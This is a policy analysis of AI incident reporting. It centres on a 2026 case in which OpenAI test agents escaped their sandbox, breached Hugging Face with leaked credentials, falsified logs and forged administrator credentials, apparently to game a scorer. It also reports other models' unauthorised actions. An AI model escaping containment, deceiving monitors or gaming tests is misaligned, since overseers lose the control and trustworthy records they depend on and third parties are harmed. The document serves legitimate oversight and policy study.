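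The agents got in with user credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data, part of which they reposted in public datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Nobody was physically hurt, and the known financial damage was small.

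METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents had already derived the answers they needed, but their recorded reasoning shows they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, then announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On July 19 OpenAI began an investigation after an alert about agents attacking its internal network, and on July 20 staff connected those agents with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public the next day.

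### What OpenAI knew before July 11

OpenAI had missed several earlier signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The technical report describes three occasions on which its staff saw part of the problem:

| Date | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know of the board or grasp its importance |
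| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about, and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |

By July 8 agents were back on the internet through a different flaw, and they had built a new message board.

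The June 27 decision probably seemed more reasonable then than it does now, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan for weaknesses, and responders may have seen little reason to treat one more scan as an escape. The July 5 finding is harder to excuse, because by then agents had seized a system that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI treated this as a security fault and repaired it without asking why the agents were behaving this way. As at Reagan National, people close to the danger had seen it, but no rule specified how to respond.

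### Near-miss, small harm or both

The breach harmed Hugging Face, which lost control of servers, credentials and private data and had to clean up afterwards. It was also a near-miss relative to the disasters that frontier safety laws are meant to prevent, because a harmful sequence of events began but stopped well short of them.

How reassuring the outcome is depends on why the attack stopped. Hugging Face's detection worked. OpenAI's containment failed, and its monitoring produced no alert that led it to the attack until the agents attacked OpenAI's own network. Activity on the message board also fell after many agents' runs ended early on July 12, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then. The agents' aim, a test score, probably also limited the damage. Several hundred agents with the same access and a destructive goal could have done far more.

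Two episodes in the breach were near-misses in a stricter sense. Agents planted a tampered software image in OpenAI's internal systems, where other jobs could have run it, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. They also altered a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed a change to it, but nobody merged the proposed change into the working product.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI's wording is notable because developers usually have reason to play such events down. But OpenAI also has reason to present the breach as an industry-wide problem, and it adds in its summary that many other companies' models will soon be as capable.

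### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the term four limbs:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialized.
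3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

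The first and third limbs require at least an injury, and the second requires harm from a catastrophe. Only the fourth can apply before any harm occurs. A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of its most dangerous model until someone was hurt, unless the theft involved deception by the model.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident arose from internal use of the model. The report is exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

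Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is the part of SB 53 best suited to a model that the developer never planned to sell. But it covers only what a company has assessed, which will not include an event the company has not understood.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's term and definition for safety incidents. Sidhu and colleagues recount that an earlier version tied these incidents to a threshold for critical harm, set at death or serious injury for 100 or more people or $1 billion in damage. Illinois's SB 315 defines the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The Illinois bill therefore adds another state without widening what developers have to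 report, so an event that falls outside the definition in California will probably fall outside it in all three states.

### Was the breach really below the threshold?

Jonathan Snow, who runs homeland security at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the same outlet that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The office has not publicly explained how it applied each part of the legal test, but the first three parts were clearly not met. Losing control of the agents or access to a model's weights would count only if someone had been injured, and nobody was. The damage also fell far short of a catastrophe.

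The fourth limb has three parts, and the breach has to satisfy them all.

**Deception to subvert controls or monitoring.** When Arnold and Llerena examined this in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's report has since shown that they had. The agents extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete records of what they did. In about 7% of the records that METR evaluated, agents had falsified something, always on a small scale. They also forged administrator credentials to get past OpenAI's access controls.

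On balance, the first part looks satisfied. The agents falsified records that a developer reads to find out what its agents did. This impairs monitoring whatever the purpose, though OpenAI could answer that the agents did it to fool the test's scorer, a grading tool that is arguably neither a control nor a monitor. Forged credentials fit the word "controls" better, although a court might doubt that deceiving a login system is deceiving the developer.

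SB 53's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the fourth limb, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. Press accounts described it more broadly. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit an assigned piece of software. OpenAI did not design it to find out whether agents would falsify their records or break into an uninvolved company, so the breach probably also meets the requirement that the behaviour occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

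The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the best ground for the officials' conclusion. Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest requirement to meet, because a breach with little financial damage falls far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. They add that most improvements in AI make the possible consequences of an agent's actions more serious. If that were enough, almost any misbehaviour by a stronger model would meet the requirement.

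The opposing argument relies on the definition of catastrophic risk, which lists three routes to catastrophe. The breach involved two of them: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and agents evading their developer's control. It did not cause harm on the scale the definition describes, but the fourth limb requires increased risk, not harm on that scale. The safeguards on the models OpenAI sells, which these agents lacked, do not help its case much, because the definition covers risks from "development, storage, use, or deployment".

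Whether the risk increased depends on the baseline, which SB 53 does not specify. An attack by 700 cooperating agents surely raised the estimated risk above what officials believed in June, but these agents may have been no more dangerous than the average for equally capable models running under equally weak safeguards. The second baseline makes the officials' reading defensible, though far from the only reasonable one, and Snow gave that reading 16 days before METR published the evidence of falsified records.

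Doubtful cases are hard to settle because the developer decides first whether an event qualifies. Members of the public can submit their own reports, but the section on reporting gives them no way to contest a developer's conclusion that an incident was not reportable. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its 15-day reporting deadline was August 4. At the August 10 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), OpenAI's John Lindsay said he could not yet give a legal classification because the investigation was continuing. Arnold and Llerena object that the law is circular, since a developer has to know whether its model deceived it, and whether the danger has grown, before it owes the report that is supposed to help the government find out.

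### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led other developers to look for similar events. Several came to light over the following months, some of them long after they had happened:

- **A German website (May).** Reuters reported in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked it. OpenAI had not disclosed this, according to Mission Local.
- **Anthropic's test breaches.** After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake and its models had entered real organizations' systems. It disclosed them within days of OpenAI's announcement, as did Meta with a similar breakout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.
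- **US visa forms (May and August).** An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic told the government and disclosed this in October, up to five months later. The department processed none of them.
- **A false tip to the Philadelphia police (July).** Anthropic detected in late September that one of its models had sent it, and told the police in early October.

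The last two come from *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). In the Philadelphia case, nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. A deadline that runs from discovery cannot shorten that delay, and may even reward a company for looking less often. A developer's silence is also weak evidence that no breach occurred. Anthropic found its three breaches only because another company's announcement gave it a reason to search.

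### Voluntary inquiries and a federal demand

After the breach, OpenAI decided for itself what to stop. It blocked ExploitGym from running on July 20, reported that the affected family of research models had been shut down by July 23, and stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25. It also delayed its largest training runs. Anthropic told the August hearing that it had stopped testing when it found its own breaches. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and members of Congress asked OpenAI for records with little success.

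The most informative inquiry was also voluntary. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, largely using AI tools they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the events of May, the later compromise of its own network, and its response. It could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says any removals important to the conclusions are noted in it.

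METR concedes that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its findings. Still, an investigator who needs a company's goodwill to gain access is exposed to a mild form of capture, however honest the people involved. The terms METR and OpenAI agreed also did not cover what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June, which was the most important question for regulating on warnings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

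Federal officials became more demanding in October, when the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the group put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents.

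The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance. As Hoefer describes it, the guidance's main term, "super intelligence control incident", covers cases where an agent does something significant without being told to and so undermines its operator's safeguards, whether they restrict the task or keep the agent under human supervision. An event can qualify even if it affects no one outside the company, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

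These definitions avoid most of the difficulties with SB 53 because they don't depend on deception or on a forecast of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach is plainly a control incident, and the unauthorized internet access in late May probably was too. An agent's failed attempt to get online on May 8 looks like a near-miss. The guidance also recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, find root causes and strengthen controls before restarting. That advice would have given OpenAI good reason not to resume testing two days after the July 5 discovery, but developers can ignore it.

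### Where to set the threshold

Even OpenAI, whose leaders opposed an earlier California safety bill, now wants SB 53 strengthened. The most detailed proposals are in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and having serious cases independently investigated. Developers would have to keep specified data, make it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible, and carry out plans to fix what failed, and the lessons would be shared across the industry. GovAI also suggests piloting a safe harbour, or limited legal protection, for companies that report early and candidly. It notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities, but that EU rules don't require an independent investigation either.

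Arnold and Llerena would start with model theft and loss of control, which they think should be reportable even when no one is harmed. They would give an agency the power to investigate and to adjust the list of reportable incidents by regulation. During an emergency, a company could send a bare notice first and the details later.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) is more protective of the existing law, which it presents as a first step for producing evidence. It recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, build up independent evaluation, and decide early how officials will sort incident reports. Its contributors have close ties to the parties: one author has since moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to OpenAI.

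There is a reasonable case for keeping the threshold narrow. The Carnegie report warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. Sidhu and colleagues note that checking large numbers of alerts takes a lot of human work, and METR has found in other tests that models routinely try to cheat. If every such attempt counted as a near-miss, the state would receive thousands of reports that nobody had time to read, much as FAA staff had thousands of close encounters on file. It is also unclear how to count near-misses, since the July breach could be one incident or 700.

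The strength of this argument depends on what the recipient can do with a report. In an invented example, a report costs $50,000 to write and review (C) and the possible loss is $1 billion (L). If reporting lets officials avert 1% of that loss on average (e), the rule p > C/(eL) makes it worthwhile whenever the chance of the loss (p) exceeds 0.5%. If reporting averts only 0.01%, because the office can do little more than file the report, the chance has to exceed 50%. SB 53 lets the office review incident reports, forward them to other authorities and summarize them once a year. The law contains no power to halt a test, though California has since proposed one. A broad duty to report is therefore more worthwhile if somebody also has the staff and authority to respond.

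A narrower near-miss rule would avoid most of the flood of reports. The rule could require companies to report each case in which an agent enters an outsider's systems or takes administrator control of the system containing it, and to report lesser attempts only as quarterly totals. This would probably produce few individual reports, since Anthropic's search of 141,000 logs found three intrusions into real organizations. The NTSB similarly separated the 85 closest encounters near Reagan National from the total of 15,214.

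The deadline would have to change too. If such a rule had kept SB 53's 15-day deadline, OpenAI's report on the July 5 discovery would have been due on July 20, a week after the attack ended. Even if the rule had covered the June 27 scanning, that report would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the attack. Only a report on the events of late May would have been due in time, around June 10. For that, the rule would have had to cover unauthorized internet access, and the team that saw it would have had to tell the people at OpenAI responsible for reporting.

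## The EU AI Act: powers that do not wait for harm

Like California's, the incident rules in the European Union's 2024 AI Act apply mostly after harm has occurred. But the Act also gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers over general-purpose AI models that it can use before any harm occurs. If testers found that a model on sale in Europe could break into hospital networks, but nobody had yet used it that way, the developer would have no serious incident to report. The Commission could still demand the developer's test results, examine the model and tell the developer to withdraw it.

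These powers are unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the EU with 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only the EU placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models elsewhere had the power to act on their findings.

### Incident reports and realized harm

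Article 3(49) of the Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

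*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the third outcome as a partial exception to the rule that harm must come first, and as difficult to apply. A developer would have to list every relevant obligation, work out what would infringe each one, and find signs of an infringement in its own data.

Two articles turn this definition into a duty to report. *Article 73*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their providers (the Act's word for developers and sellers) must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not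 alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The same definition of a serious incident applies, so neither article requires a company to report a near-miss.

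Whether the July breach of Hugging Face was a serious incident is debatable. The best argument for counting it as one is that the agents copied private data, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. To use the third outcome, an authority would have to show that the copying broke a particular obligation.

A deeper problem with waiting for harm, according to Gomez and colleagues, is that the developer often can't see it. If a model gives someone usable help with a biological weapon, the developer has a record of the conversation but may never learn what the person did next. They propose escalating immediately when a model gives that kind of help, when its weights are stolen or when the developer loses control of it, whether or not harm has followed. They tried their criteria on ten incidents. The near-miss criterion caught an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, which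 had caused little harm but could have caused a great deal. However, the framework discarded an alleged ricin plot that they label a near-miss. They chose the incidents and designed the framework, so the exercise shows that such a criterion can work but not how reliably.

### From an alert to a recall

The supervisory powers are in four consecutive articles, which the Commission's edition reproduces as *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*.

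| Step | Evidence required | Who decides | What the provider can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (90) | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk category | The scientific panel, by majority | The article gives no right of reply |
| Request for information (91) | No sign of danger, but the information must be necessary to assess compliance | The Commission | It may get a dialogue beforehand, and then it must answer |
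| Evaluation (92) | Too little information to assess compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | The AI Office, after consulting the member states' Board | It can explain its tests and safeguards in a dialogue, and object to the outside experts |
| Mitigation (93) | A "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, arising from an evaluation | The Commission | It can offer commitments, and has the right to be heard under Article 94 |
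| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (93) | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission | The same |

The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts on June 1, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). An alert therefore needs at least 31 votes. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard that a credible red-team finding could meet, though the panel has to set out its facts and reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving a complete alert to either use its powers or close the matter without acting.

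A request for information requires even less evidence, which makes sense because answering one burdens a developer much less than losing a product would. The Commission must state the request's purpose and set a deadline, and it can fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to send a request.

An evaluation under the Act can go much further than METR's voluntary inquiry at OpenAI. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, lets the Commission seek access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, up to the level of access the company's own staff have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The AI Office can start an evaluation in response to an alert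 or without one.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for a recall. The EU law principle of proportionality should fill much of this gap, since the Commission would have to show that a milder measure was not enough. Although the article uses the word "request" for these measures, the Commission can fine providers that do not comply.

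A provider can try to settle by offering commitments during a dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and end the matter. These commitments must address a systemic risk, unlike many of the promises Anthropic made to the US Commerce Department in June.

The 2026 regulation adds a faster route by letting the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent, with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. The power could cover many dangerous models, because failing to reduce a systemic risk is itself an infringement. But Articles 90 to 94 of the Act don't mention interim measures, so a company could argue that the Commission had no authority to create them in procedural rules.

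### What a provider can contest

Article 94 gives providers of general-purpose models the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on product surveillance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). RGPD's *Article 94* summarizes these as rights to be informed, to present arguments and to challenge a decision. Article 18 requires an authority to state its exact grounds and normally to give the company at least ten working days to respond. If urgency makes that impossible, the authority can act first but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

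A company facing a fine has more detailed protection. The Commission sends it preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential passages removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see unredacted versions, but neither they nor the company can see the internal papers of the Commission or the scientific panel. These rights apply to proceedings that may end in a fine, so a provider told to withdraw a model would have to rely on the more general terms of Article 94.

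The provider can also challenge a binding decision in the EU courts. Judges usually allow the Commission some latitude on technical questions, but they can check its reasons and evidence. Anthropic had almost no prospect of getting an American court to do that in June. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so without a court order the model could stay off the market until the case ends.

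People who think the Commission is doing too little have fewer rights. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain, and if the complaint leads to proceedings for a fine, the Commission must hear the company before closing them. The AI Office must explain why if it refuses the panel's request for information. The rules don't require it to explain why it closes an alert, which leaves the panel's experts in much the same position as the tower controllers at Reagan National.

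### Near-misses under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. The Code goes a little further than Article 55 by recognizing near-misses, meaning events that could have become serious incidents but did not.

However, the AI Office learns of a near-miss only if the signatory judges it to be material. The Code requires each signatory to give the AI Office a report on its model, including why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The signatory has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a near-miss, has materially undermined that justification.

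This filter could easily miss a warning like the agents' message board, whose importance OpenAI's leaders did not recognize before the July breach. A company that has not understood an event will probably not conclude that the event undermines its safety case.

South Korea's guidance on AI in the financial sector sets a lower threshold, requiring a report when there is concern that an incident may occur. A firm doesn't have to wait for damage, or decide that a warning has undermined its whole justification for using a system. "Concern" is vague, though, and a cautious firm might report almost anything. That is easier to manage in finance, where supervisors already receive regular reports. The rule is also narrow and would not normally cover a developer's internal tests. This fits the pattern Schwab and colleagues found outside the EU, where reporting duties mostly fall on firms that use AI,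 through channels built for other purposes.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The July breach happened just before the Commission gained that power. On July 31, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials expected more information and were considering a formal follow-up.

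The AI Office's "first tool of choice" is informal technical dialogue with providers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and it can use formal powers when dialogue is not enough. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, less than a month after it gained the power. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two groups. One concerned security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the dialogues. If Mondaq's account is right, most of the requests did not concern dangerous behaviour, although Arab 48's less detailed account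 describes the 30 companies' replies as being about safety and security.

In September the Commission linked its formal requests to the agents that had escaped from their tests. A spokesman said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, convened the scientific panel on October 9 and later confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported. The Commission had found the two companies' voluntary answers inadequate, according to a Euronews report cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The October reports list the same topics as the first group of August requests, so they may partly describe those letters.

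The October reports mention advice from the panel but no qualified alert. That is only weak evidence that the panel issued none, because its rules require it to publish opinions and recommendations, subject to confidentiality, but don't mention alerts. Hardwareluxx also noted that the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no penalty.

The inquiry may depend on whether the Act covers a model still being tested. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but begin to apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The argument matters most for the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release.

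If the official is right, the Commission can investigate an escaped test model, but only after the escape. The unauthorized behaviour that OpenAI staff saw in May and June might still fall outside the Act. Even if the Commission has jurisdiction, it can't withdraw or recall a model that isn't on the market. It would need to use its power to order mitigation to make the company change how it contains and monitors the model.

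### Speed, information and independence

The EU design is much better suited to a disputed red-team finding than the June order against Anthropic was. After a report like Amazon's, the Commission could have asked for Anthropic's own tests, then commissioned an independent evaluation of whether the jailbreak was as narrow as the company believed. The Commission would have had to give reasons for any restriction, and Anthropic could have answered them.

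These powers take time to use. Suppose the AI Office takes its full two weeks to consider an alert, the provider takes another two to answer a request for information, an evaluation lasts four weeks and the provider then has two weeks to respond. The Commission would be ready to impose a measure after ten weeks. The Act doesn't require every step, and interim measures could be much quicker, but the attack on Hugging Face escalated within hours, and no procedure of this kind can stop an attack in progress. Such a procedure could still be fast enough to act on a dangerous ability that testers find before release, or on warnings that accumulate over months.

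For those slower dangers, the main weakness is that the Commission learns about unreleased models largely from what developers disclose. It learned of the July breach through the companies too. A request for information is useful only if officials know enough to ask the right question. etailment reported that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on providers' results. These should help it measure what a model can do, but they won't reveal what happened inside a company's own tests. A duty to report a few specified kinds of near-miss would be a more direct remedy.

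The panel is well protected from industry influence. Its members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public. The panel is less independent of the Commission, which appoints members for two-year terms, decides whether to renew them, and chooses the chair after hearing the panel's recommendation. The Commission also provides the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Still, members can prepare an alert without anyone's permission, and the Commission can dismiss them only on limited grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a breach of confidentiality.

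Political pressure is more likely to affect what happens after an alert. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht, a critic of the EU's approach, who argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that the United States treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic imperative. The Commission has confronted large American companies before. In July it fined Google €890 million under a different law, but that was for conduct that had already happened. Recalling a model on suspicion would immediately take a tool away from European businesses in order to prevent a harm that might never have occurred. The Commission also negotiates trade with Washington, so it would have reasons unrelated to the evidence for closing an awkward alert. Closing an alert for those reasons would be harder if the rules required the Commission to publish each alert, with confidential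 details removed, and its reasons for taking no action.

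## Nuclear power: measuring how close a near-miss came

Before the European Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, it needs a "serious and substantiated concern", but the AI Act gives no way to measure one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has quantified such concerns since 1979. When a pump fails or a valve sticks, its analysts estimate how likely the event was to lead to core damage in the reactor. The agency uses similar estimates to help decide how closely to watch the plant afterwards. The method works best for faults that the analysts understand. In 2001 they had to apply it at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to a fault they had only just discovered.

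### The same valve, twice

Davis-Besse had already been the site of one famous warning on September 24, 1977, when the plant lost part of the water supply that carries heat away from its reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Within six minutes the remaining water had reached its boiling point. An operator took about 25 minutes to realize that the valve was stuck and close another valve to stop the leak.

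Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, recalls the event in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014). The event began almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, where the operators took more than two hours to stop the leak and about half the core melted. Babcock & Wilcox had built both reactors. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers had warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but nobody acted on the warning in time. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its other customers.

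The proposal to study such events systematically came before the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in response to a September 1978 report by its Risk Assessment Review Group. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme began in the summer of 1979, a few months after the accident, and published its first major report in 1982.

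### Conditional core damage probability

Plant operators must report certain events to the NRC, whose staff analyse the possible precursors. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains the two measures they use. If an event could have started an accident, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the probability of core damage given the event and any equipment failures that came with it. If equipment was broken but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

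Analysts treat the failures that occurred as certain. They assign equipment that worked its usual probability of failing, because it might not work next time. This method corrects the error that Dillon and Tinsley described, in which people take a lucky escape as proof of safety.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor loses its main water supply and one of its two emergency pumps, pump A, fails to start. Pump B starts and the core is unharmed. An event tree sets out how the same event could have ended:

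| Pump B | Relief valve | Operators | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts (98%) | Closes again (99%) | No action needed | 0.97020 | Safe |
| Starts (98%) | Sticks open (1%) | Stop the leak (95%) | 0.00931 | Safe |
| Starts (98%) | Sticks open (1%) | Miss the leak (5%) | 0.00049 | Core damage |
| Fails (2%) | Not relevant | Cool the core by hand (90%) | 0.01800 | Safe |
| Fails (2%) | Not relevant | Fail to cool it (10%) | 0.00200 | Core damage |

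Multiplying along each row gives its probability, and adding the two rows that end in core damage gives 0.00249, or about 1 in 400. If pump A had been available, with the same 2% chance of failing independently, the probability would have been about 1 in 1,850. Pump A's failure made core damage between four and five times as likely.

The result depends heavily on why pump A failed. If the cause was a badly made part that pump B also contains, pump B's chance of failing might be 20% instead of 2%, and the probability of core damage would be about 1 in 50. A backup pump adds much less protection if it has the same fault as the first, just as a second AI test adds much less if it uses the same grader.

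A fault is a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. The cut-off is sometimes higher for events that could start an accident, which keeps most routine shutdowns out of the count. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000, and it reports significant precursors to Congress. The invented event above would be significant. According to an NRC description of the programme, the agency aims to have no significant precursors in a year.

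These cut-offs leave few enough cases for analysts to study each one. An NRC summary counted 149 precursors over a decade, whereas the FAA had thousands of unranked encounters near Reagan National. The scale also separates minor faults from narrow escapes. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, workers kept the core cool with improvised repairs. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, by the science advocacy group UCS, reports that the NRC later estimated that another fire that disabled as much equipment would have a 39% chance of damaging the core.

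The accuracy of the estimates depends on the failure rates used to calculate them. An early NRC document compared operating records with WASH-1400, a 1975 study of reactor risk. One type of pump had generally failed 10 to 100 times as often as the study assumed. The staff thought such corrections might triple their best estimate of the probability of a core melt. They could make the correction because plants had been running these pumps for years and reporting the failures.

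### From a number to a response

A precursor score does not itself oblige the NRC to do anything to the plant. That link comes from the Reactor Oversight Process, the agency's system for inspecting and rating plants. When inspectors find that an operator's poor performance has caused a fault, they give the finding a colour. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) bases the colours mainly on how far the fault raises risk above the plant's normal level:

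| Colour | Added chance of core damage, per year | Added chance of a large early release of radiation, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Up to 1 in 10,000,000 |
| White | Up to 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Yellow | Up to 1 in 10,000 | Up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | More than 1 in 100,000 |

A serious fault that was not the operator's doing gets no colour, although the precursor programme can still score it.

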